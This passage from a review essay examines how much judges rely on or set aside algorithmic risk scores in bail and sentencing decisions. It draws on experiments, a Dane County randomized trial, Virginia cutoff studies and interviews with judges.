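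It fits prosecutors better than probation officers, who also write reports meant to help the court. Respondents may have been more used to sentencing advice from prosecutors and probation officers. The researchers also suggest that people may accept a machine's forecast without accepting its view of what punishment is right, and that courts don't yet commonly use algorithms to recommend sentence lengths. Neither of these explains why the experienced judge did no better than the algorithm.

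Of the three experiments, this one offers the most support for the discounting view, because respondents weighted the same recommendation differently depending on its source. But they knew who the source was. A judge who sees an unfamiliar brand name on a risk report does not know what its maker wanted, and so cannot consider the maker's motives as respondents perhaps considered the prosecutor's.

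### Eight judges who received an explanation

In *If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?*, Yacoby, Green and colleagues (2022) gave eight sitting judges more information about a score instead of a warning. The judges, who came from two states that use the PSA, talked through their decisions in video interviews. They had an average of 16.4 years on the bench and each got through an average of 4.4 cases in about an hour.

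The researchers based the cases on real ones from an Iowa county and invented the names and other personal details. Each judge saw the charge, the defendant's risk factors, the PSA scores and a recommended release option from A, the least restrictive, to F. After deciding, the judge saw a "counterfactual explanation", which lists small changes to the defendant's record that would have led to a different recommendation. For example, it might show that one fewer missed hearing would have changed the recommendation from D to C.

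This kind of explanation gives a judge some of the information that the weights would reveal. If a 19-year-old would have received a milder recommendation at 23, the judge knows that youth made the difference and can decide whether it should. If tiny changes raise and lower the recommendation, the judge might trust it less.

At first, none of the eight used the explanation this way. They mistook the changes for new facts about the defendant. One judge thought a defendant with two missed hearings now had only one, and others couldn't work out how the same person could have become both more and less risky. When the researchers explained that the changes were hypothetical, the judges disregarded them and kept their original decisions.

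After four interviews, the researchers added a live presentation with examples of how to use the explanations, and asked the next four judges to explain the idea back. Nearly all did this well, but the judges still misread the explanations during the cases and, once corrected, ignored them.

Yacoby and colleagues attribute the judges' tendency to ignore the explanation more to legal training than to a lack of statistical knowledge. Judges often consider what would have happened if someone had acted differently, such as whether a victim would have been hurt if the defendant had driven more slowly. But to them, a defendant with a different criminal record is a different person, who is not in court. Ignoring the explanation is sensible from this point of view, but the judges missed that the explanation was about the PSA.

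This doesn't show that knowing more about a score has no effect on how much weight judges give it. The judges saw the information but didn't treat it as information about the instrument, so it didn't lead them to adjust their trust. They also saw it only after they had decided. One judge came close to the reasoning the researchers had hoped for, saying that if a single change moved the recommendation several steps, they would wonder about "the underlying math" and ask someone to explain it. A judge should do this when a score is easy to trace, but this was one judge's answer to a hypothetical question.

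### What those judges said about the scores

Before seeing any explanations, the judges described how they used the PSA. One claimed never to look at its recommendations in court and thought the tool was not valid at all for domestic violence cases. Another "pretty much disregarded the risk scores" and was more interested in the risk factors listed beside them. Several cared most about the charge and whether it involved violence.

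Other judges gave the scores more weight. One accepted the recommendation at either end of the scale but went back to the individual risk factors for a score of 3, 4 or 5. Another followed the recommendation when it was close to the judge's own view, for the sake of consistency. Both had also told the researchers that they relied mainly on the details of the case. These accounts could both be true, but a survey that recorded only the reliance on case details would have made these judges look less dependent on the PSA than they were.

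A third judge had been following the recommendations because officials, who were running the PSA as a kind of pilot program, had asked for this so they could find out how well it worked. A high agreement rate in this judge's court would therefore partly reflect compliance with that request. Arnold Ventures maintains that nobody requires or expects judges to follow the recommendations.

The judges complained about the PSA's accuracy and relevance, and none of the complaints that Yacoby and colleagues quote concerned who had built it or how openly. One would expect this because the PSA's weights are public, so the interviews can't show how the same judges would have treated a secret instrument.

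Publishing the PSA's weights had not made it clear to everyone who used it. One judge who used it regularly objected that a defendant aged 20 or younger, with no criminal history and only one charge, had scored 2 for new criminal activity. The judge seems to have expected the score to match the number of charges, but it predicts a new arrest on a scale that starts at 1, and the extra point probably came from the defendant's age. The judge was discounting the PSA because of a misunderstanding that the published weights could have cleared up.

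### Experiments that change the maker or the secrecy

No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have given judges the same risk score while varying its stated maker or whether its formula was public or secret. Recent experiments have varied other things.

Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, ran two experiments in which 7,651 participants judged, as outsiders, how fair a decision procedure was. The sentencing, bail and arbitration decisions were made by a human, by an algorithm, or by a human who had reviewed an algorithm's recommendation. Someone who thinks it unfair for a judge to consult an algorithm may still be influenced by its score when making the decision.

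A trial registered as *Algorithms and Legal Decisions* planned to include every public prosecutor in the Czech Republic in 2025. The prosecutors recommend sentences in two hypothetical theft cases, some with a risk score and some without. The researchers also vary how public the score is. This could test one of the pressures behind the reliance view, since a prosecutor who ignores a score may worry more about blame if other people have seen it. The trial does not vary who made the score, so it won't measure whether prosecutors discount scores of unknown origin.

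Experiments with real judges have mostly compared having a score with not having one. In *Impact of Risk Assessment on Judges' Fairness in Sentencing Relatively Poor Defendants*, 340 judges with criminal sentencing experience decided a hypothetical case. The researchers varied whether the judges received risk information and whether the defendant was poor. The study had more than ten times as many judges as Kennedy's survey, so recruiting enough judges for an experiment on a score's origin is at least possible. For actual court cases, *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) found only one randomized trial of this kind with full public results, which tested whether judges decided differently when they had the PSA.

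In a mock-trial experiment, some participants read a risk assessment from an expert and others read one from a machine-learning program. Participants had ethical concerns about using machine learning in sentencing and advised against it, but the source of the assessment did not affect the punishments they recommended. Kennedy and colleagues found the same gap between opinion and action. Even in this experiment, though, the expert and the program differed in more than how easily a court could trace them. An expert can come to court and answer questions, as Brennan did in Zilly's case, and people may also trust a human witness for reasons unrelated to method.

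## Whether scores change judges' decisions

Mock trials don't show how much judges rely on a risk score in real cases. The simplest way to find out is to randomly choose the cases in which the judge sees the score.

### A randomized trial in Dane County

Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, describe what they believe was the first randomized trial of how a risk score affects judges' actual decisions. It tested the PSA in Dane County, Wisconsin, from mid-2017 until the end of 2019. A court clerk numbered new cases in order of arrival, and staff gave the judge a printout only in even-numbered cases. The printout showed the PSA scores, the accompanying recommendation, and the age and criminal history used to calculate the scores. Prosecutors could not choose which group a case went into, because only the clerk knew which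 number was next.

The judge chose between cash bail and a signature bond, which requires a signed promise to return to court but no payment. The last digit of the case number, which determined the group, has nothing to do with the defendant, so the difference in agreement between the two groups estimates reliance on the score.

Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, give the counts for 1,891 cases, which produce these percentages:

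| | Score withheld (943 cases) | Score shown (948 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Decision matched the recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| Cash bail, all cases | 25.2% | 25.6% |
| Cash bail when the PSA recommended cash bail | 43.3% | 51.6% |
| Cash bail when the PSA recommended a signature bond | 14.9% | 11.4% |

Seeing the score raised the judge's agreement with the PSA's recommendations by 5.6 percentage points, with a plausible range of about 2 to 10. Overall harshness did not change, and by coincidence 705 defendants in each group received a signature bond. The printout seems to have made the judge harsher when the PSA recommended cash bail and more lenient when it did not, and the two effects canceled out. The first shift is just large enough to be statistically significant, but the second could be due to chance.

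Imai and his colleagues concluded that the PSA had little overall effect on the judge's decisions. That is correct for the number of people who had to post cash bail, but the judge did rely on the score slightly.

The trial also shows that a high agreement rate reveals little about the score's influence. A judge who assigned signature bonds at random, at the rate this judge used them without the score, would have matched the PSA's recommendation about 57% of the time, because both mostly favor signature bonds. The real judge agreed with the PSA 70% of the time without seeing the score, and seeing it raised agreement by 6 points, to 76%.

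### What one judge can show

*Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* points out that a single judge made all of these decisions. The range of 2 to 10 points accounts for chance in which cases got a printout, but not in which judge took part. Another judge in the same building might have ignored the PSA or followed it every time.

The printout also gave judges a recommendation and a list of missed court dates that would otherwise have been harder to find. A judge who changed a decision after reading it may have reacted to either of these rather than to the score. The judge in every case also had a police affidavit, and sometimes heard from the lawyers about the defendant's job, family and record. Still, part of the 5.6 points could come from easier access to the criminal history rather than from the PSA's prediction.

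A different problem is that the judge saw the PSA score in only half the cases. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions* suggests that a judge who wants to treat all defendants alike might ignore the score in the cases that have it, or learn its pattern and apply it to the cases that don't. Either habit would shrink the measured difference between the two groups of cases.

In the article's simple model of the first habit, a judge starts following a score only after seeing it in more than a certain share of cases. If that share were 60%, the judge would ignore the score in a trial that showed it in half the cases, but follow every recommendation once the court adopted the score for everyone. In the article's other models, a judge becomes less responsive after seeing many high-risk results or many wrong predictions. These models and simulations establish only that the trial could have understated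 reliance, not that it did.

The published figures are also interim ones, covering about 40% of the cases in the trial.

To assess whether the judge relied on the PSA too little, Ben-Michael and colleagues compared decisions with what defendants later did. They counted a decision as wrong if the judge set cash bail for someone who would have behaved well on a signature bond, or gave a signature bond to someone who then missed court or faced a new arrest. Showing the judge the PSA did not clearly reduce these errors. Following the PSA's recommendation in every case would have led to more unnecessary cash bail than the judge's own decisions did, whether or not the judge saw the PSA.

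So this judge may have had good reason, unrelated to the recommendation's origin, to give it little weight. In the updating rule, a low *w* can explain the result without any doubt about *q*. The recommendation also reflects the county's own policy, so a judge could accept the PSA's prediction and still think the county too quick to demand cash.

### Agreement among judges who follow simple rules

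*Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (Manchanda, Chen and colleagues, 2026) helps explain the 70% agreement in the odd-numbered cases. The researchers studied more than 22,000 bail decisions by 21 magistrates in Harris County, Texas, which includes Houston. For each magistrate, they looked for a decision tree, a short series of yes-or-no questions about the defendant, that would reproduce the magistrate's rulings.

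Decision trees no more than five questions deep matched the rulings with 75% to 100% accuracy, and with at least 85% accuracy for 17 of the 21 magistrates. The most important factors across magistrates were the defendant's age, the number of previous warrants and certain types of charge. Risk assessment instruments rely on much the same information, so a magistrate's rulings can resemble risk scores even if the magistrate has never seen one.

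These figures overstate the trees' accuracy, though. Manchanda and colleagues first excluded the rulings that no good tree could explain, which made up between 2% and 33% of cases, depending on the magistrate. If a third of the cases are excluded and a tree is right about 90% of the rest, it is right about only 60% of all cases. The magistrates also refused a personal bond, which lets the defendant leave without paying, in 82.5% of cases, so a tree that always predicted refusal would have been right equally often.

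The more useful finding for research on scores is that the magistrates often disagreed with one another. Each ruled the same way on similar cases about 76% of the time, but any two of them agreed on such cases only about 55% of the time. Two magistrates disagreed in 94% of cases involving people aged 24 or younger.

Most risk scores treat youth as a strong sign of risk. A magistrate who is strict with young people will therefore agree with such a score far more often than a lenient one, even if neither has read it. A court administrator who ranked judges by agreement and called the top half "users" of the score would be sorting them largely by how strict they are with young people.

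### Defendants just above and below Virginia's cutoff

Virginia's Nonviolent Risk Assessment recommends an alternative to prison or jail for defendants who score below a cutoff. Defendants just below and just above the cutoff are almost equally likely to reoffend, so if their sentences differ sharply, the recommendation is the likely cause. Virginia did not assign scores at random, but this comparison, which economists call a regression discontinuity design, approximates random assignment for the few defendants near the cutoff.

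*Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) compares defendants just above and just below the cutoff, using felony sentences from the instrument's early years. Those just above it were 6 percentage points more likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23% longer.

The method fails if the person who fills in the worksheet takes a point off a favored defendant's score to get it under the cutoff. This was possible in Virginia, where a probation officer or prosecutor fills it in. If officials had been choosing whom to help, one would expect a sudden change at the cutoff in defendants' age, race, recent convictions or guideline sentence, but Stevenson and Doleac found none.

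Simply comparing defendants on the two sides of the cutoff would have given a much larger estimate than 6 points. Judges diverted 44% of the defendants whom the instrument recommended for diversion and 16% of the others, a gap of 28 points. Most of that gap probably reflects differences between the two groups, since people with short records and low scores tend to get lenient sentences anyway. The two figures are only roughly comparable, because a diversion can also mean a short jail term in place of prison.

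The jump at the cutoff is good evidence that the recommendation changed sentences, but weaker evidence that judges believed the prediction. The judges, or the lawyers who negotiated the sentences, reacted to whether the box labeled "Recommended for Alternative Punishment" was ticked. That box is on the worksheet's cover page, and a judge who wants the actual score has to turn to a later page. One extra point on the score adds almost no information about a defendant's risk, so a judge who was tracking risk closely would hardly react to it.

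The cutoff also affects whether a judge must explain an alternative sentence. Virginia's judges must give a written reason when they depart from the sentencing guidelines, but an alternative sentence for a defendant below the cutoff counts as following them. A judge who gave the prediction no weight might still choose the lenient sentence more readily when it required no explanation, which would produce a jump in alternative sentences at the cutoff.

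The lawyers matter because roughly 88% of Virginia's felony convictions came from guilty pleas, and the risk result was available during plea bargaining. Some plea agreements fix the sentence, and the judge can only approve or reject the agreement. Stevenson and Doleac acknowledge that prosecutors account for much of what the paper describes as judges' behavior. Prosecutors presumably try to guess what a judge will accept, but part of the 6 points may reflect their own reliance on the score rather than the judge's.

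### What the instrument did to sentences overall

To estimate how Virginia would have sentenced people without any instrument, which the cutoff cannot show, Stevenson and Doleac compared eligible defendants' sentences before and after the instrument's statewide launch in July 2002. They then subtracted the change among defendants who were not eligible for the assessment, because sentences could have changed for other reasons. If sentences had fallen by a month in both groups, for example, the estimated effect would be zero. This method, known as difference-in-differences, assumes that the two groups would have followed the same trend without the instrument. Their trends were similar in the years before the launch.

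The state had introduced the risk instrument to keep more eligible defendants out of prison, but on average they were about as likely to be jailed as before, and their sentences were about as long.

Sentences moved in opposite directions within this average, rising by about 10% for the riskiest fifth of defendants and falling by about 7% for the least risky fifth. Stevenson and Doleac had no scores for people sentenced before the launch, so they estimated them from age, criminal record and other facts. The worksheet could recommend only leniency, but judges seem to have taken a missing recommendation as a bad sign and passed harsher sentences. The buyer in Milgrom's model similarly assumes the worst when a salesman withholds information.

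Virginia's separate risk instrument for sex offenders could only authorize longer sentences, by raising the top of the guideline range for people with high scores. Defendants just above the first cutoff were 6 percentage points more likely to be incarcerated than those just below it, and their sentences were about 34% longer. Yet after the state adopted the instrument in 2001, people convicted of rape became 5 percentage points less likely to be incarcerated, and their sentences fell by about 24%.

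Stevenson and Doleac think low scores gave judges political cover. If a judge is lenient with a defendant who then attacks someone, the judge can at least point to the defendant's low score. Several judges told Stevenson and Doleac that they thought this way. The researchers call this the Willie Horton hypothesis, after a prisoner whose crimes featured in attack advertisements during the 1988 presidential election.

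Judges may use a risk score to protect themselves from criticism without believing it or knowing where it came from, as long as it looks official. This complicates the disagreement over untraceable scores. A score from a secret formula might offer less protection once a reporter starts asking questions, but that is a concern about publicity rather than accuracy.

### Young defendants and Black defendants

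Being under 30 added 13 points to a defendant's score on the Virginia instrument, more than the 9 points for five or more previous incarcerations. Judges did not fully follow this weighting. Among defendants with the same score and guideline sentence, they were 6 to 7 percentage points more likely to divert those under 23 than older ones.

After the instrument's launch, defendants under 23 became 4 percentage points more likely to be incarcerated relative to older defendants. Stevenson and Doleac estimate that the increase would have been 15 points if judges had followed every recommendation. The judges' departures from the recommendations therefore prevented most of the increase, but looking only at those departures would hide that judges still relied on the instrument enough to make sentences for young people harsher.

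Judges were about 3 percentage points less likely to divert Black defendants with scores above the cutoff than white defendants with similar scores. Statewide, racial disparities did not clearly change after the launch, although the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a moderate increase in sentence length. But among the judges who reacted most to the cutoff, Black defendants' sentences grew by about 17% relative to white defendants'.

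Stevenson and Doleac themselves advise some caution about that last figure. They identified the most responsive judges by the size of the jump in each judge's own cases, and with few cases per judge, some will look responsive by chance. The judges who do respond more may also differ from their colleagues in other ways.

The effect of risk information also depended on the defendant's wealth in an experiment by Skeem, Scurich and Monahan, in which 340 judges considered a hypothetical case. Stevenson and Doleac report that risk assessment widened the gap in sentences between poorer and richer defendants, perhaps by bringing negative stereotypes about poverty to mind.

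### How the effect faded

The jump at Virginia's nonviolent cutoff was largest in the first two years, fiscal 2003 and 2004, and then shrank. In most later periods it was too small to distinguish from zero. The share of low-risk defendants whom judges diverted fell much less, from 45–50% in the early years to 35–40% by 2017. Judges may therefore have nearly stopped relying on the score, even though how often they agreed with it declined only slowly.

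Stevenson and Doleac suggest that judges used the instrument at first because the form was new and training sessions reminded them to, or that they tried it and did not find it useful. Neither explanation involves secrecy, and the instrument was just as public in 2015 as in 2003. Judges can therefore stop relying on a score even when it remains just as traceable.

The training explanation does not rule out the discounting view. Judges who had just attended training on the instrument probably knew more about who built it and how well it predicted than judges who took office ten years later. If judges relied on it because of that knowledge, their reliance would fade as the knowledge did, even though the documents stayed on the commission's website. The 2017–2018 survey of Virginia judges cannot settle this, because nobody seems to have asked the same questions in 2003.

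In the journal version of their article, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) reach the same broad conclusions and report no detectable gain in public safety.

### Recommendations as a change in incentives

In a study of bail recommendations in Kentucky, the economist Alex Albright argues that a recommendation can change a judge's decision without changing the judge's opinion of the defendant. Algorithms, in this account, can affect decisions by changing the judge's incentives as well as by supplying a prediction. For example, a judge who follows a recommendation to release a defendant can share the blame if something goes wrong.

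Incentives of this kind would weaken the link between whether judges can trace a score and whether they rely on it. Suppose a judge thinks a secret score is worthless and would release the defendant, but the report recommends cash bail. The judge may set cash bail to avoid being alone in favoring release. In the updating rule, *q* is zero and the judge's estimate of risk hasn't changed, but the decision has. A researcher who looked only at the bail order would conclude that the judge relied fully on the score, even though asking the judge about the defendant's risk would show that the judge had disregarded it completely.

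Albright also found that decision-makers differed in how often they followed the recommendations. As an unintended result, recommendations for lenient bail widened the gap between Black and white defendants with identical risk scores.

Risk scores can widen racial disparities even if every judge treats Black and white defendants alike. For example, one county might have mostly white defendants and a judge who follows every lenient recommendation, while another has mostly Black defendants and a judge who ignores them all. White defendants would then benefit more than Black defendants with the same scores. Stevenson and Doleac give a similar explanation for earlier studies of pretrial release, by Albright and by Stevenson alone, in which racial disparities grew after courts adopted risk assessment. Most of the growth came from regional differences in how much judges used the tool.

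These results mean that a statewide average mixes judges who follow a score with judges who don't. If the judges who follow it are the ones who know where it came from, the view that judges discount scores they can't trace would be right about every judge, but the average wouldn't show it.

### What a small average can hide

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's conclusion of "at most modest effects" fits the results from Dane County and Virginia. They also report that judges often override risk assessments, and that there is little evidence about when overriding makes a decision better or worse. Their review synthesizes mostly American studies found through targeted searches, and they say it is not exhaustive.

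The average effect is modest because in most cases the score has nothing to change. The judge in Dane County would have agreed with the PSA about 70% of the time anyway, so the printout could bring the decision into line only in the other 30% of cases. The 5.6-point rise in agreement means that the judge switched to the recommendation in at least 19% of those cases, and in more if the judge also moved away from the recommendation in some other cases because of the printout. With so few cases, the figure could plausibly be as low as 6% or as high as 32%, but even 10% would be a noticeable influence.

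A study of average harshness can also miss opposite effects on different groups. In the Dane County trial, women received cash bail in 21% of cases without the PSA and 16% with it, while the rate for men rose from 26% to 28%. Either change could be due to chance, and Imai and his colleagues describe their evidence of different effects on men and women as only suggestive.

Effects near a cutoff are not always large. Virginia's instrument had its best chance of making a difference at its cutoff, where the recommendation changes, but even there it changed the incarceration decision for only about one defendant in seventeen. In later years it may have changed nothing. The cutoff that matters most is the judge's own, such as the 45% risk at which the judge in the running example detains someone. Researchers can't observe that cutoff, and it may be far from the instrument's.

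Overrides also differed between the two places, with the Dane County judge mostly departing toward leniency and Virginia's judges mostly toward severity. When shown the printout, the Dane County judge overrode 48% of recommendations for cash bail but only 11% of those for a signature bond. At sentencing, Virginia's judges rejected 56% of recommendations for diversion and gave diversion to only 16% of defendants without such a recommendation.

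One possible reason is that the recommendations set different defaults. In Dane County, the recommendation was cash bail more often than the judge thought necessary. In Virginia, the recommendations followed the state's target for keeping people out of prison. A high override rate may therefore show mainly that a judge and a policymaker disagree about how many people to lock up.

### Published instruments and secret ones

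The table lists the effects that are reported as numbers. The last row is Judge Babler's own estimate in the Zilly case. It has no comparison group and is included only because COMPAS is the best-known secret instrument.

| Instrument and decision | Traceability | Method | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| PSA, bail in Dane County | Weights published | Random assignment, one judge | Agreement up 5.6 points; share of cash bail unchanged |
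| Virginia's nonviolent instrument, sentencing | Published | Defendants on either side of the cutoff | Above it, 6 points more incarceration and sentences about 23% longer; smaller after the first years |
| Virginia's nonviolent instrument, sentencing | Published | Before and after adoption, compared with ineligible defendants | No net change |
| Virginia's sex offender instrument, sentencing | Published | Defendants on either side of the first cutoff | Above it, 6 points more incarceration and sentences about 34% longer |
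| Virginia's sex offender instrument, sentencing for rape | Published | Before and after adoption, compared with ineligible defendants | 5 points less incarceration and sentences about 24% shorter |
| COMPAS, one sentence in Barron County | Weights secret | The judge's own account | Six months added to the prison term |

Every study in the table with a comparison group concerns an instrument that a judge could have traced. These studies show that some judges rely on scores a little, at least for a while, but they do not estimate how much less the same judges would have relied on a secret score.

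The judges may not have traced these scores. Most of the Virginia judges who answered the 2017–2018 survey did not call themselves very familiar with the state's instrument. If most judges never knew how it worked, the 6-point jump at the cutoff is evidence that judges rely on scores they have not traced, which supports the reliance view. If they learned about the instrument in training and then forgot, the jump fits the discounting view better.

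Bo Cowgill has compared pretrial defendants on either side of COMPAS cutoffs, a method similar to the one Stevenson and Doleac used in Virginia. The difference between the two places would not measure the effect of secrecy, because the decisions and the cutoffs also differ. Pretrial judges decide in minutes about people who have not been convicted, while Virginia's sentencing judges have a guideline range, a worksheet and often a plea agreement in front of them. Crossing a COMPAS cutoff changes a label from "low" to "medium", whereas crossing Virginia's changes what counts as following the guidelines.

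The numbers also measure different things. The 5.6 points in Dane County are a rise in agreement across all of one judge's cases, while the 6 points in Virginia are a rise in incarceration among people near a cutoff. So although both instruments are published, the similar figures don't show that judges everywhere rely on public scores to about the same degree.

The jump in Virginia nearly vanished within a few years, although the instrument stayed public. Suppose that crossing a COMPAS cutoff raised detention by 3 points (an invented figure), half the initial jump in Virginia. The gap would not establish that secrecy had cut reliance in half, because it could come entirely from how long each instrument had been in use.

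## Why judges set scores aside

A judge who overrides a risk score may distrust it because its maker keeps the formula secret. The judge may also know something the instrument leaves out, object to one of its factors, or have missed the page with the score on it. Overrides support the view that judges discount scores they cannot trace only if the scores' unclear origin is one of the reasons for them, and court records rarely give the reasons. Several researchers have therefore interviewed judges and watched them work.

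### A published instrument that judges ignored

Pennsylvania's sentencing commission developed its Sentence Risk Assessment Instrument in public. Between 2017 and 2019 it received more than 100 public testimonies, most of them hostile, and researchers at Carnegie Mellon University audited the instrument before its launch. Pruss interviewed 15 criminal court judges from five counties about the result, along with three probation officers and four current or former commission staff. (Her abstract gives a total of 23, one more than these add up to.)

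She approached 86 judges, and 15 (17%) agreed to talk. Judges who know about risk assessment are probably more willing to discuss it, so her sample should overstate how many judges used the instrument. Even so, only two of the 15 said they consulted it regularly, and neither could remember a case where it had affected their decision.

Judges most often complained that the instrument was no help. It only suggests that a judge seek additional information, usually by ordering a presentence report, and the judges already had settled habits about when to order one. Some ordered a report for every trial case, some only for serious cases, and some almost never. Nearly half thought the reports were unhelpful, since in many counties they contain little that a judge can't learn by talking to the defendant. A report can also take 60 days or more, and one judge refused to keep a defendant in jail that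 long "because some computer program said so".

Other judges barely knew the instrument existed. One did not believe that the county used it and phoned a supervising judge during the interview. All but two had some misconception about it, such as believing that the form shows a risk score.

The commission's own figures fit these accounts. In its initial analysis, presented in 2021, the commission found that the instrument had not affected sentencing. The commission had also intended judges to change how often they ordered reports, but they had not done so. These findings make it less likely that Pruss's judges were unaware of the instrument's influence. But the analysis could cover only the first year or so, during the pandemic.

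Pennsylvania's judges disregarded the output of a traceable instrument, but they never saw the score, only the label "Additional Information". One judge told Pruss that the label might raise "some concern about how dangerous the defendant is". But low-risk offenders get the same label and outnumber high-risk ones by more than four to one, so a judge who took it as a warning would be wrong about four times in five. It is reasonable to ignore such a label, and judges who do might still respond to a score of 8 out of 10 if they saw one.

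A few of the judges knew a lot about risk assessment. If the main obstacle were not knowing where a score came from, these judges should have used the instrument more than their colleagues did. Of the four who were well-informed supporters of other risk instruments, only one claimed to consult this one regularly, and it had never changed that judge's decision to order a report. One supporter preferred the more detailed Ohio instrument that the local probation office already used, calling it "shinier and faster". Another judge trusted the instrument less because the audit had found the high-risk category less accurate than the low-risk one, which the judge worried could harm minority defendants.

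### Pretrial hearings in four large courts

Judges do see scores in the pretrial hearings that Esthappan (2024) describes in *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*. The study covers four large urban US courts, identified only by region (Northwest, Midwest, South and West). Between July 2022 and July 2023, Esthappan interviewed 27 of the 61 judges assigned to pretrial hearings there and 46 pretrial officers, prosecutors and public defenders, and spent 50 hours observing the Midwestern court. Hearings lasted from 30 seconds to 15 minutes, most commonly about five minutes.

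Judges used the scores most when they had little else to go on. A judge whom Esthappan calls Judge Brown said that when a defendant had a high score, he looked for the reason and decided whether he agreed with it. When he had rushed into court without time to read the file, he went straight to the score. He therefore relied on the score most when he had done the least to trace it, the opposite of what the discounting view predicts.

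Judge Williams doubted some of the information behind the scores, because part of it came from defendants. She still used very high and very low scores but found the middle ones less helpful. Judge Miller followed the score when he was inclined to release someone without payment, because it was "more accurate than your gut". In other cases he treated it more as a guide he sometimes had to depart from.

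Judges often set a score aside when it clashed with their view of the charge. Judge Garcia described a 62-year-old caught with about 0.1 gram of crack whose long criminal history had led to a high score. She thought the score exaggerated the risk. Months later, Esthappan watched her detain a man with a low score who was accused of battery involving a gun with an extended magazine. She said the charge outweighed the score, and she had earlier complained that the scores don't account for weapons. In both cases she knew enough about the instrument to object to what it counted or left out.

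Doubts about where scores came from were most visible in the Southern county, where judges were more skeptical than elsewhere and hardly knew the pretrial officers who prepared the scores. These doubts are about who filled in the form rather than who designed it. A judge might trust a published formula and still worry that a stranger had entered the wrong number of convictions. The comparison rests on eight judges in that county. Each of the four courts also used a different instrument, so the judges may have been reacting to the instrument rather than the officers.

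### Resistance in one criminal court

In *Technologies of Crime Prediction*, Brayne and Christin (2021) compare a large urban police department with a midsized criminal court. Police officers and legal professionals both resisted predictive software, partly because they feared it would make their skills less valuable and let managers monitor them. According to Pruss, resistance was strongest where an instrument had also become a way to supervise staff.

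Angèle Christin's *Algorithms in practice* (2017) compares legal professionals with web journalists and finds a gap between how people are supposed to use algorithms and how they actually use them. During her court fieldwork, judges told her that they ignored the risk scores and relied on their own training and experience. No judge, prosecutor or defense lawyer mentioned a score in the hearings she watched. The score sheets were usually near the end of long files and, unlike other pages, had no handwritten notes.

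A judge can read a score sheet without writing on it or mentioning it, so silence in the courtroom is weak evidence that judges ignored the scores. But the unmarked pages are at least consistent with what the judges said, and they are harder to explain as an effort to impress an interviewer than those statements are.

Christin found that probation officers sometimes adjusted the data they entered until the instrument produced the score they thought a defendant deserved. Publishing the formula would not solve this traceability problem, because a judge who knew every weight might still not know that the officer had decided on the score first.

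Schwarting and Ulbricht (2022), in *Why Organization Matters in "Algorithmic Discrimination"*, use Christin's observations to explain why COMPAS has limited influence. They distinguish between "if A, then B" rules, which leave no choice, and rules that set a goal and let people choose how to reach it. COMPAS uses the first kind of rule to turn answers into a score. Judges use the score under the second kind, because they must reach a lawful decision but can choose which information matters. Judges also have long professional training and strong legal protection for their independence, so a court administrator can put a score in the file but can't make a judge use it.

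They also argue that COMPAS mostly repeats facts found elsewhere in the file, so it gives a judge more to read without adding much. On this account, judges would set COMPAS aside even if its formula were public. The argument goes too far if they mean that the score deserves no weight, because a statistical formula may combine familiar facts better than a judge does. The overlap is a reason to give the score less weight.

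Schwarting and Ulbricht did no new fieldwork, so their article and the two by Christin should not count as three separate findings. It is also unclear how much of the evidence concerns COMPAS, since Pruss describes the tool in Christin's study only as a pretrial instrument. Schwarting and Ulbricht also cite a study by Hartmann and Wenzelburger in which court staff found COMPAS scores useful as one piece of information among many. The secrecy of the formula evidently had not led those staff to disregard the scores.

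### How often judges mention a score's origin

The table sorts the reasons for setting scores aside. None of the studies counted every reason, so some entries give only a rough idea of how common a reason was.

| Reason | Pennsylvania judges (Pruss) | Four pretrial courts (Esthappan) | One criminal court (Christin) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubt about origin or method | Some judges, usually as a secondary reason | Strongest in the county where judges barely knew the officers preparing scores | Some doubt about for-profit makers |
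| Information the judge already has | Nearly half found presentence reports unhelpful | Not a main theme | Central to Schwarting and Ulbricht's interpretation |
| Disagreement with a factor | Two judges objected to the use of age | Common, especially over old convictions | Not a main theme |
| Professional autonomy | Common | Many judges insisted on using their own discretion | Main explanation |
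| Fear of blame | Not a main theme | Several judges feared news coverage of a release | Fear of monitoring by managers |
| Lack of time or access | Common; many couldn't find the result | Lack of time made some judges use scores more | Not a main theme |

Christin's fieldwork provides the clearest example of doubt about who made a risk score. Stanford News (2017) reports that people working in the courts were skeptical of instruments built by for-profit companies, and it quotes a former prosecutor on the subject. This doubt fits the view that judges discount scores they cannot trace, but the report does not show how many judges shared it or how much less weight they gave the scores as a result.

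In Pennsylvania, a judge worried about discrimination asked Pruss, "Who's making the determinations? Who's interpreting the statistics?" Another wanted to know how the risk assessment worked and said, "Show me the math". Such judges doubt a score because they haven't traced it, even though they could have found much of this information on the commission's website.

But Pruss says that distrust of the predictions usually came up later in an interview, once she asked about other concerns. Her list of about forty recurring themes includes racial bias, the instrument's failure to capture a defendant's humanity, and judges' confusion about the form, but not secrecy or an unknown maker. Slightly more than half of her judges supported using risk assessment somewhere in the criminal process, so a general dislike of statistics does not explain why they ignored this instrument either.

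Most complaints from the judges Esthappan quotes concern particular factors, such as unemployment, or errors in the information defendants provide. None of these judges objects to a secret formula. The eight judges who were shown explanations of the PSA also complained about accuracy and relevance rather than who made it.

One reason judges rarely complain about secrecy is that researchers have mostly interviewed them about published instruments, which give them little cause to. The interviews are therefore better evidence that judges have many other reasons to set scores aside than that secrecy doesn't bother them.

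Documentation would do little about most of those other reasons. In *Judging Risk*, Garrett and Monahan (2020) found that most of the Virginia judges they surveyed thought recidivism risk should be considered in sentencing eligible offenders, but most also said they lacked adequate alternatives to prison. A judge without those alternatives might know the score's weights, believe the score, agree with the recommendation and still send a low-risk defendant to prison.

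Fear of blame can also change how judges respond to an instrument, even when the instrument stays the same. Esthappan cites research by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, which found that after a highly visible event, such as the arrest of an unrelated local defendant for a violent crime while on release, judges became more likely to impose harsher conditions than the score suggested. The formula was no harder to trace after such an event, but judges had been reminded of what Judge Jones called their "worst nightmare", releasing someone who then hurts somebody.

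### Whether to believe the reasons judges give

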